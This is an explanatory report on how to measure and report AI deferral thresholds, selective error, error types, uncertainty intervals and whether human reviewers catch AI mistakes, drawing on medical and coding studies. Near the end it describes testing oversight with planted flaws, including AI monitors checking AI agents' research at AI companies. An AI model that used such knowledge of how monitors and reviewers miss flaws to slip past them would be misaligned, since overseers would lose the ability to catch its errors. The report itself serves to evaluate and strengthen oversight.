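A growing queue can also be a reason to change the threshold. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, worked out the best rule for an AI that shares a queue of cases with human experts. The system should defer a case if the AI's chance of being right is below

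threshold = 1 − (cost of one more deferral ÷ cost of a wrong answer)

Deferring a case to an expert takes the expert's time and delays other cases. If a wrong answer does 100 units of harm and a deferral does 10, the system should defer when its answer has less than a 90% chance of being right. If a backlog raises the harm of a deferral to 30, that threshold drops to 70%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would then go unchecked, though an expert would have reviewed it on a quiet day. When the queue is full, the system can't defer at all.

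This is a sensible way to use limited staff, but a single reported threshold may not describe the system. The deployer would need to report the range of thresholds and how long each was in force. The model also assumes that experts are always right. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead lets human accuracy vary with accumulated workload, and its system keeps that workload between a lower and an upper limit.

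### Which figures belong together

Each figure about deferral can look good at the expense of another, so a report needs all of the following for the same period and the same kind of case:

| Figure | What a buyer or regulator could miss without it |
|---|---|
| Deferral rate | A low selective error may come from answering fewer cases |
| Threshold, and who set it | A change in results may come from a changed setting, not a better AI |
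| Selective error | Answers that nobody checks may often be wrong |
| Error on deferred cases | Staff may do no better than the AI on the cases they receive |
| Reviewer capacity | Staff may have to rush, or the queue may grow |
| Waiting time | Patients may get a correct answer too late |

It matters who set the threshold because choosing one involves a judgement about harm, and a provider that fixes the threshold for all its customers makes that judgement for them. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of emergency chest X-rays, points out that missing a collapsed lung is much worse than prompting an unnecessary second look, and argues that this difference should guide the choice.

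Selective error is the hardest of these figures to obtain in daily use. Saketos and colleagues note that their system gets feedback on whether an answer was right only if it defers the case. If it overestimates how often answers at some confidence level are right, it stops deferring those cases and no longer gets the feedback that would correct the estimate. To prevent this, their method assumes the worst about a confidence level until experts have checked enough cases.

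In PRAIM, radiologists still read the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the AI had tagged as normal, and they found 20 cancers among them. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if these examinations had been cleared automatically, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. They could make this estimate only because radiologists had read the examinations tagged as normal. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the AI.

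A deployer can get similar evidence by having staff check a random sample of the answered cases. If the hospital checked 400 scans a month and the true selective error was 2.5%, it would expect to find about ten errors, and its estimate of the error rate would have a margin of about 1.5 percentage points either way. At five minutes a scan, the checks would take about 33 hours a month. They would reveal a large rise in the error rate within a month and a smaller one after several months. For some diseases, staff would also need later test results to know which readings were right.

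### What if the rate varies from site to site?

A provider might object that it can't state a deferral rate because the rate depends on the customer's cases, and the evidence partly supports this. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI systems that sort out normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. The share of X-rays the AI handled ranged from 15% to 53% in studies of hospital patients and from 43% to 99.8% in studies of the general population, where more people are healthy. The systems also differed, so the populations can't account for all of the variation. A buyer who saw only the share handled wouldn't know that the system with 99.8% also missed a third of the abnormal X-rays.

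Variation can be much smaller between similar sites. In the mammography simulation by Leibig and colleagues, the same thresholds correctly cleared 60.7% of examinations at the six sites that had supplied training data and 63.0% at two new sites.

The objection is a good reason to divide the reporting. The provider can publish the whole curve, with the threshold for each point and a description of the test cases. The deployer can report its chosen threshold and the resulting deferral rate and errors. A hospital can also compare its deferral rate with the provider's to detect differences from the test before it knows which readings were right. If the provider's curve shows 20% deferral at a certain threshold and the hospital sees 35% at that threshold, its patients or scanners probably differ from those in the test.

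### When one group's cases go to people more often

An overall deferral rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients belong to a minority. If the AI defers 500 of their scans (50%) and 1,500 of the other 9,000 patients' scans (17%), the overall rate is still 20%.

Deferral may protect the minority. In the hospital example, staff err on 15% of the deferred scans, and the AI would err on 25% of them. But if deferred scans wait two months, minority patients also bear most of the delay. Which effect is larger depends on the waiting time and on the staff's and the AI's error rates for that group.

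A group can also suffer because the AI defers too few of that group's cases to people. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five image and text datasets on which AI models had learned misleading shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It may then miss the fluid in patients who have no tube, including those not yet diagnosed.

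Average accuracy rose in all five datasets as the models deferred more cases, but the group with the lowest accuracy often gained little. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, deferring half the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%. In a test on photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell because the model was more confident when it was wrong. Deferral can't correct confident mistakes, since they pass the threshold and aren't handed to a person.

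When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any deferral, deferral helped all groups. This training requires group labels, which developers may not have. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) offers a correction that developers can apply to an existing model and that limits both deferral and disparity between groups. With either method, a report should give coverage, selective error and the error on deferred cases separately for each group large enough to measure.

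Unequal deferral may also be unlawful. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) consider AI that withholds uncertain predictions from the person making a decision. They argue that the uncertainty threshold can amount to indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010 even if it is the same for everyone. For example, a lender's AI may be less certain about applicants from some groups because the lender has less data on them. Those applicants then go to manual review more often, wait longer, and depend more on which loan officer they get.

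The lender could defend the threshold as a proportionate way to reduce errors, but it would have to show that human review does reduce them and that less harmful alternatives would not be enough. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the reviewer every prediction and attach a warning to uncertain ones, because this puts everyone through the same process and discards no information. They accept that warnings could also make decisions worse, and cite evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favour already advantaged groups.

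Their argument rests on legal analysis and two hypothetical cases, one about lending and one about the risk of reoffending, and includes no new experiment. It also concerns an advisory arrangement, where a person makes every decision. Under deferral, applicants who aren't sent to a person might get no human attention at all, and being sent to one could be an advantage. A court would need to know the waiting times and errors for each group to tell whether it was an advantage or a disadvantage.

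### What a stream of similar cases does to reviewers

Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. In the hospital example, 10% of all scans show disease, but 25% of the deferred ones do. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect with real chest X-rays, where collapsed lungs made up 3.2% of the training images. The study tested three deferral methods, including an ordinary confidence threshold. When the AI deferred about 10% of all cases, it deferred between 38% and 48% of the cases of collapsed lung.

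A hospital may want people to see these cases. But Pesenti and colleagues also found that a lopsided mix can make people less accurate. They asked 226 non-experts to sort 150 galaxy images that an AI had deferred into "smooth" and "non-smooth". Smooth galaxies made up 90%, 50% or 10% of the images, depending on the group.

| Share of smooth galaxies | Accuracy on smooth galaxies |
|---|---|
| 90% | 62% |
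| 50% | 72% |
| 10% | 79% |

Participants did worse on whichever type was more common. This was surprising, because earlier studies of airport and cancer screening had found that people tend to miss rare targets. Participants may have expected a more even mix and begun to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times. In the lopsided groups, they were more likely to be wrong when they switched answers after a long run. This analysis was exploratory, and the researchers don't consider it conclusive.

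Radiologists might react differently, because they have training and expect most screening scans to be healthy. The participants also received no feedback, although that is common in real review work too. The result is still a reason not to assume that staff will be as accurate on deferred cases as on ordinary ones, especially since knowing that the AI withheld its answer can also affect their decisions. The deployer should measure staff errors on deferred cases specifically and report how common each type of case is among them. Pesenti and colleagues also suggest telling reviewers that the mix of cases may be uneven, which would take almost no effort, though they didn't test whether it helps.

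## What should be reported about the kinds of error?

Selective error and combined error count a missed tumour and an unnecessary follow-up test as one mistake each. To tell them apart, a buyer needs the four counts behind the rate. For the 8,000 scans that the hospital's AI answers itself, they are:

| | AI says "diseased" | AI says "healthy" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased scans | 450 | 50 (misses) | 500 |
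| Healthy scans | 150 (false alarms) | 7,350 | 7,500 |
| Total | 600 | 7,400 | 8,000 |

The usual rates all come from this table, but they divide by different totals:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 50 ÷ 500 diseased scans | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 150 ÷ 7,500 healthy scans | 2% |
| Share of flags that are right (positive predictive value, or precision) | 450 ÷ 600 flags | 75% |
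| Share of clearances that are right (negative predictive value) | 7,350 ÷ 7,400 clearances | 99.3% |
| Accuracy | 7,800 ÷ 8,000 scans | 97.5% |

Sellers often quote sensitivity (also called recall), which is one minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

Accuracy can't replace the other rates, because most of the scans are healthy. A program that called every scan healthy would be 93.75% accurate and miss every diseased patient. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a skin-cancer app that claims 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that never reported it could score about as well. Accuracy also doesn't show how many errors are misses and how many are false alarms. With 150 misses and 50 false alarms, the hospital's AI would still be 97.5% accurate,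 but its miss rate would be 30%.

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, solves the first problem, since the program that labels everything healthy scores only 50%. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard for evaluating computer vision, requires this or a similar correction when some classes are much rarer than others. But balanced accuracy doesn't solve the second problem. The hospital's AI scores 94%, and so would an AI with 98% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which would make 10 misses and 750 false alarms.

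A buyer could instead weight the errors, for instance by counting one miss as ten false alarms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that anyone who sets such a weight assumes that a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of the health service, which is ethically controversial. If the provider publishes the four counts, each buyer can at least choose its own weights.

### Flags are less reliable where disease is rare

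Suppose a screening programme uses the same AI on 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease. With a 10% miss rate and a 2% false-alarm rate, the AI flags 90 of the 100 diseased scans and 198 of the 9,900 healthy ones. Only 90 of its 288 flags are right, about 31%, compared with 75% at the hospital. In general, if *d* is the share of scans that show disease, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

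share of flags that are right = *d*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*d*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *d*)*f*]

A provider can exploit this without misreporting anything. If half the scans in the test set show disease, 98% of the same AI's flags would be right. Providers should therefore report the share of diseased cases in the test alongside any predictive value, so that a buyer can recalculate it for its own patients. The result would still be an estimate, because the miss rate could rise too. Screening tends to find disease earlier than a specialist clinic does, and early disease may be harder to see.

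### Errors that count the same but matter differently

A count of errors doesn't show what kinds of error a system makes. AI scribes, for example, listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* used simulated medication histories to test a scribe that processed video as well as audio. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong. Nine of these errors were wrong dates of birth, and another recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

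A false alarm on a scan usually leads to another test and some days of worry, while a missed tumour may become untreatable. A report should therefore count errors by severity, using grades that the provider fixed before seeing the results. It should also state whether the harm was still reversible when someone found the error.

It matters who grades the severity of errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of UK general practitioners, 52% of the 141 who used AI scribes considered the errors insignificant or minor. They could judge only the errors they had noticed, and the survey did not include their patients. A larger evaluation by Asgari and colleagues, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, classed 44% of the fabricated statements in AI-written notes as serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

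Reports should count high-confidence errors separately, because these errors stay above the threshold. A buyer should ask, for example, how many of the 72 errors left at the hospital's stricter threshold were misses.

Reviewers also can't see every error from the material in front of them. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into its note and the other carried 12. Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words were carried over most often, 8 out of 10 by one scribe and all 10 by the other. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would find that the note matches what she heard, and could discover the error only by asking the patient again or checking other records. Her review offers little protection against such errors, so a report should separate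 them from errors visible on the screen.

The number of distinct causes is worth reporting alongside the number of errors, because one cause can produce many errors. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI examined 247 students on their programming exercises and graded them without human review. Students filed 23 appeals, and 13 arose from a single recurring error, which staff then corrected for everyone affected. One repair can remove many errors of this kind, but they can also affect thousands of people before anyone notices the pattern, especially if each reviewer sees only a few cases.

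### What replaces the table for generated text

The two-by-two table needs cases with one right answer. A discharge summary has many acceptable versions, and there is no sensible way to count all the false statements it avoided making. It can still go wrong in ways that people can count, as long as each count has a suitable denominator:

| Kind of error | Example | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The note mentions a blood test that nobody ordered | Fabricated statements ÷ all statements in the note |
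| Contradiction | The note names a different drug from the one prescribed | Contradicted statements ÷ all statements in the note |
| Omission | The note leaves out the patient's depression | Missing facts ÷ important facts in the source |
| Wrong source | The note cites a report that doesn't contain the result | Unsupported citations ÷ all citations |
| Inconsistency | Two runs on one recording list different doses | Cases with conflicting answers ÷ cases run more than once |

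Omissions take the most work to count, because someone must first list what the note should have contained. They are also easy to miss, since a reviewer who reads only the finished note has nothing to compare it with.

A problem can look larger or smaller depending on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note, so a seller and a critic could quote different figures for the same system. Asgari and colleagues found fabrications in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences. If such errors occurred independently, about 26% of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one.

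The rule for counting matters just as much. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined a test of 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for purchase. Each had processed the same two simulated consultations. Nine fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. In at least one consultation, 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health, but only six did so in both. The audit's chart shows the six, and a summary by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, gives the omission rate as 30%. By the looser rule it would be 85%. (The institute adds that the results apply to tools in use up to summer 2025, and newer ones may do better.)

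Definitions of "hallucination" vary too. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, doctors applied the word to reasonable inferences that nobody had stated on the call, although they didn't consider these inferences inaccurate. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study in African primary care, counted fabricated or clinically inaccurate information and found it in 50 of 1,469 pieces of AI advice (3.4%). Fourteen of those were misread drug names or abbreviations, and for another 20 the evaluators' comments didn't make clear what was wrong. Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" measures how often models guess. A provider should publish its definition and some graded examples with any hallucination rate it reports.

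### How far graders agree

People usually have to decide whether a generated statement counts as an error, and they often disagree. Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, had 31 clinicians grade the same 30 summaries. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

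kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each mark 80% of items as correct, they would agree on 68% of items by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 80% of items, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. In the study, the median kappa between pairs of clinicians was 0.36. Agreement was lowest on medication, where clinicians also reported the most fabrications.

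Another statistic from the same study, the intraclass correlation, was 0.945, which seems to show near-perfect reliability. Deschepper and colleagues attribute this partly to almost everyone answering "yes" to simple questions about layout. A provider could quote either number, so a report should give agreement separately for the items that matter.

Graders agree more when the question is narrower. In the interpreter study, graders looked for known mistakes and agreed on 39 of 40 decisions. This gives buyers a reason to include recordings with known facts and planted errors in their tests, alongside open-ended grading of real cases.

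AI can also do the grading. In *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, a language model scored summaries against the patient's full record, and clinicians only designed and validated the scoring scheme. This makes large samples practical, but the grader also makes errors, so the provider should compare its grades with people's on a sample and measure its error rate. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, specifies at least two independent experts for each review.

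### Right once and right every time

Most tests run each question once, which hides inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, they averaged 85.8%. When one success in several tries was enough, all five scored 100%, so they could solve the tasks, but not reliably.

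Suppose two systems each answer 97% of questions correctly. The first always fails on the same 3%, so if each question is asked four times, it still answers 97% of them correctly every time. The second fails at random, so it answers only 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, correctly all four times. Testing can identify where the first system fails, and the deployer can send those cases to people. The second system may fail in use on a case it passed in testing.

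The benchmark probably overstates inconsistency in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. Still, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text. Buyers of systems that read forms or images have good reason to ask for repeated runs on their own material.

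Repeated runs can also make a system look better than it is if the seller chooses which results to submit. Ontario's vendors produced their notes offline and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that they could have processed each recording several times. If a vendor did so and submitted its best note, that note could be better than the one a doctor would get from the scribe's first run.

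### How uncertain each rate is

An error rate from a test is an estimate, and its reliability depends mainly on the number of relevant cases. For a miss rate, those are the diseased scans, however many healthy ones the test includes. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty. For an observed rate *p* in *n* cases, its 95% limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

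The hospital's AI missed 50 of 500 diseased scans, a miss rate of 10% with an interval of 7.7% to 12.9%. If 50 of the 500 scans came from minority patients and the AI missed five of them, the observed miss rate for that group is also 10%, but the interval is 4.3% to 21.4%. The group's true miss rate could be less than half the overall rate or more than twice it. A report could therefore truthfully state that there was "no significant difference between groups", but that would be a poor reason for reassurance.

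Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases. To measure the minority's miss rate as precisely as the overall one, the hospital would need 500 diseased scans from that group. If the group makes up one patient in ten and has the same rate of disease, the hospital would need 80,000 answered scans instead of 8,000. Few hospitals could wait that long, but the provider can pool results from several hospitals or deliberately add scans from small groups to its test set.

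A perfect result in a small group doesn't rule out a high failure rate. The Auditor General of Ontario criticised the province for relying on a vendor's test of face-matching software on 214 people, which the vendor's own report called "too small". If those people were divided evenly among ten demographic groups, each group would have about 21. Even if the software recognised all 21 people in one group, its true failure rate for that group could be as high as 15%.

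Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that a test set can contain the right share of women and of each ethnic group, yet misrepresent combinations such as black women. But the more groups a report covers, the more misleading results will arise by chance. If it gives a 95% interval for each of 20 groups, about one interval can be expected to exclude the true rate. An unusual result in one small group is therefore a reason to collect more cases before drawing conclusions.

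The Wilson formula assumes that the cases are independent, but ten scans of one patient carry less information than scans of ten patients, and a single software fault can cause a run of errors. The provider can address this by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing patients at random from the test set, recalculating the rate each time, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of results. These intervals don't account for the risk that the test patients differ from the buyer's.

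In a non-binding guide to the EU's AI Act, Spain's AI supervisory agency already recommends that providers explain how they calculated the uncertainty of their metrics, why they chose their thresholds, and how errors differ between subgroups (AESIA, 2025).

### When the right answer is disputed, late or never checked

These rates all compare the AI's answer with one assumed to be correct, which often comes from people. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews evidence that expert judgement is noisy. In one study of programming assignments, 28 graders using the same marking scheme showed almost no agreement, and were inconsistent even when regrading the same work.

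Small errors in the reference answers can greatly distort a miss rate. Suppose the experts wrongly label 1% of the 7,500 healthy scans as diseased. The AI correctly clears about 74 of these 75 scans, which then count as misses. Its apparent miss rate rises from 10% to about 22% (124 of 575). The apparent miss rate can also be too low if the AI learned from the same experts and repeats their mistakes.

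A report should state how many experts labelled each case, whether they had seen the AI's answer first, how often they disagreed, and how they settled disagreements. It could also give the error rate with and without the disputed cases. If experts disagreed about 30 of the 500 diseased scans, including 20 of the AI's 50 misses, the miss rate would be 10% with the disputed scans and 6.4% without them.

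Later events can settle some disputes, but they take time. Of the hospital's 50 misses, perhaps ten are discovered within three months because patients return with symptoms. A report at that point would show 10 misses among 460 known diseased patients, a miss rate of 2.2%, and the figure would climb towards 10% over the next two years. The deployer should report each rate with its follow-up period and update old figures as outcomes arrive. Otherwise the newest version of a system will seem to miss the least because its misses have had the least time to be discovered.

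The problem is worse if nobody checks the cases the AI clears. Suppose the hospital sends all 600 flagged patients for further tests and none of the 7,400 others. It learns that 75% of the flags are right but finds no misses, however many there are. Appeals also tend to miss one kind of error. The 23 appeals in *Explain Your Code* are little help in estimating how often the AI marked too generously, because a student with an undeserved good grade has no reason to complain.

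The random checks that reveal selective error can also be used to estimate the miss rate. If the hospital gave full follow-up tests to 740 of its 7,400 cleared patients, it would expect to find five misses. That would suggest 50 in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 21 to 116, or a miss rate between about 4.5% and 20.5%. This estimate is imprecise, but it would expose a system that missed half of all disease. The hospital could narrow the range by repeating the check each month and pooling the results, or by sampling more heavily among scans the AI was least sure about and adjusting the estimate to account for this.

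## How can one tell whether human reviewers catch the system's mistakes?

The hospital example has so far assumed that reviewers accept every reading the AI gives, and that they read deferred scans as well as they would without an AI, but either assumption could be wrong. Reviewers may correct some of the AI's mistakes and change some of its right answers to wrong ones. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, and they may decide differently when the AI gives no answer. A deployer therefore has to measure how reviewers perform with the AI in place.

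### A trial with wrong answers and withheld ones

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 259 clinicians from nine US states on cases of acute respiratory failure. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. A patient can have any combination of them, and each needs its own treatment, so every case called for three decisions. The researchers wrote 45 cases based on real patients, whose records had each been reviewed by at least four physicians to establish the right diagnoses.

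Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the AI's predictions. The remaining 134 saw only some of the predictions and were told that the model "defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction and a few right ones, so about 11% of the withheld predictions were right.

The results below cover only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was chosen for withholding. A miss is a needed treatment that the clinician didn't give, and a false alarm is a treatment the patient didn't need.

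| | Clinicians alone | AI's predictions shown | AI's predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Miss rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False-alarm rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The drop from 62% to 50% is the effect of automation bias. Clinicians working alone got 38% of these decisions wrong, so the AI isn't to blame for every mistake in the second column. A study that only counted how often people agreed with a wrong AI would overstate the bias.

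Withholding the predictions removed the extra false alarms but none of the extra misses. Before they could continue, clinicians had to confirm that a withheld prediction gave no information about whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it as a sign of no disease. Clinicians may also have thought of the conditions still on the screen more easily than the withheld ones.

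The trial has important limits. The clinicians read written cases in an online survey, which typically took about 20 minutes, and no patient was at risk. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 22% to 42% for the miss rate without AI and 31% to 53% for the miss rate when predictions were withheld. The rise in misses was statistically significant in an analysis that allowed for differences between clinicians and between patients, but the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could have added to the later misses, although it would probably have changed false alarms too, and those stayed the same.

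It is also unclear how far the result applies to other systems. A real AI can't identify exactly which of its predictions are wrong, so it would show some wrong ones and withhold many more right ones. Clinicians in this trial also still saw predictions for the patient's other conditions. In an earlier experiment on a conservation task, cited by Jabbour and colleagues, the AI showed either everything or nothing, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong answers.

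### What eleven points would do to the hospital

The hospital's staff miss 150 (30%) of the 500 diseased scans that the AI defers. If knowing that the AI had withheld its answer raised that rate by 11 percentage points, as in the trial, they would miss 205.

| Who reads the scans | Misses | False alarms | Error rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 225 | 375 | 6% | 22.5% |
| AI alone | 250 | 450 | 7% | 25% |
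| AI and staff, as assumed so far | 200 | 300 | 5% | 20% |
| AI and staff, with the rise in misses | 255 | 300 | 5.55% | 25.5% |

The combined error would still be lower than that of staff alone or the AI alone, but the miss rate would be higher than either's. With the AI, the hospital would miss 30 more patients and raise 75 fewer false alarms than with staff alone. If a miss is more than two and a half times as bad as a false alarm, patients would be better off without the AI, unless the staff time it saves can be put to good use elsewhere.

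A report should compare the results of staff and the AI working together with those of staff alone and of the AI alone, separately for misses and false alarms. A buyer can then see whether using the AI improves on the staff's own results and whether adding reviewers improves on the AI's.

### Why an override rate is weak evidence

Many deployers can easily report an override rate, the share of the system's outputs that reviewers change. Suppose the hospital's staff also review the 8,000 readings that the AI gives and change 70 of them, an override rate of 0.9%. If 40 of the changes are right and 30 are wrong, the staff have corrected 40 of the AI's 200 errors and added 30 of their own, leaving 190 errors.

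Reviewers with the same override rate could get very different results. If a system made 200 errors and reviewers changed 70 of its decisions, 130 errors would remain if every change was right. If only five changes were right, the other 65 would add new errors and bring the total to 260, which is 60 more than if nobody had checked.

A higher rate isn't necessarily better either, as *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out. It recommends looking at the reasons for rejections, the time spent on reviews and a selection of individual cases as well. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) offers a more exact method based on signal detection theory, which separates how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones (*d*′) from how reluctant the reviewer is to change anything (*c*):

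*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)

*c* = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

Here *H* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, *F* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The hospital's staff correct 20% of the wrong readings and change 0.38% of the right ones (30 of 7,800). This gives a *d*′ of about 1.8 and a *c* of about 1.75. The high *c* means the staff are very reluctant to disagree with the AI.

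A manager might respond by telling the reviewers to challenge the AI more often. Suppose they then catch half of its errors but are no better at telling right readings from wrong ones, so *d*′ stays the same. They would also change about 270 correct readings to wrong ones. The override rate would rise to 4.6%, which might impress a regulator, but the number of errors after review would almost double, from 190 to about 370.

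Some reluctance to change the AI's readings is reasonable, because it gives 39 right readings for every wrong one. If missing a wrong reading does as much harm as changing a right one, the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* implies that reviewers should change a reading only when what they see is at least 39 times as likely with a wrong reading as with a right one. If missing a wrong reading does ten times as much harm, the figure drops to 3.9. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds that two ways of presenting AI advice can lead to the same overall performance but different patterns of error, because people set different thresholds for accepting the evidence.

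A useful report would give *H* and *F* with the counts behind them, but the hospital's ordinary records don't contain these figures because they don't distinguish the 160 errors that staff missed from the correct readings they approved.

### Checklists and tests

An auditor could check only whether oversight is in place. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this approach with testing how well oversight works. A checklist might ask whether reviewers have been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. It is cheap and easy to apply, but reviewers who catch no errors could pass. Without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could always justify its choice afterwards.

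Researchers could test reviewers by having them oversee the system for a set time and recording whether they notice its errors and override the outputs they should. This requires people who know how to run such studies, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for instance whether to do so after each software update or change of staff.

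Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, perhaps by testing only if the checklist gives no clear result. That seems too generous to checklists where mistakes can do serious harm, because even a clear pass gives no information about how many errors reviewers catch. There are at least four ways to find out more:

| Method | Main cost | Main source of bias | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
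| Three-arm trial (person, AI, both) | Thousands of extra readings, with a known right answer for each | Reviewers know they are in a study | Whether the combination beats both baselines |
| Planted errors | Writing the errors and removing any that get through | Planted errors may be easier or harder than real ones | What share of such errors reviewers catch |
| Blind second reading | A second full reading of each sampled case | The second reader also makes mistakes | How far people decide differently when they see the AI's answer |
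| Review time and logs | Little, if the software already records them | Activity is a poor sign of attention | That a proper check did not take place |

**Three-arm trials** give the most complete answer. The hospital would need about 8,200 scans in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 5% and a 6% error rate, if each arm uses different scans. At five minutes a scan, the staff-only arm would take about 680 hours of staff time, while the AI-only arm would take almost none. The provider can more easily pay for the trial because it can spread the cost over many customers.

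A trial can also make reviewers look more alert than they would be in ordinary work, where they might approve dozens of correct answers before seeing a wrong one. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, half of the cases with AI included at least one prediction from the set that was mostly wrong.

A tester can plant errors in the system's output and count how many the reviewers catch. This takes less work than finding real errors because the tester already knows the right answer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with an AI coding agent. Each did six tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained a "silent defect" that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they failed, they rated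 their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Asking reviewers how sure they are would therefore be a poor substitute for testing them.

Most participants checked the code, but often in a way that couldn't reveal the defect. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would. Participants did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks. A targeted check produced evidence of the defect in only 35, and participants failed to recognise it in five of those.

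Testing can also change reviewers' behaviour. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain part of the rise, since no group went without feedback. Either way, reviewers at a hospital that announced a week of testing would probably catch more errors that week than they normally do. Planting a few errors throughout the year would give the hospital a more accurate measure of their normal performance.

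The catch rate also depends on which errors are planted. The share that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one programming task to 75% on another, so a provider could largely determine its catch rate by choosing easy or hard errors. Real mistakes from the system's past use would make a fairer test. The test should include correct answers too, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Even with 100 planted errors, the estimate would be imprecise, since a catch rate of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%.

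*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes using planted flaws to test oversight at AI companies, where AI monitors now do most of the checking of AI agents' research. The test would measure the share of flaws that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss, as well as the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a review, and from the review to a fix. According to the paper, nobody has yet published such a test of the human reviewers.

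In a **blind second reading**, another person reads a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a variant in which the reviewer records a judgement before the AI's answer appears. It also recommends checking a sample of the cases where the reviewer and the AI agreed, since rubber-stamping would show up there.

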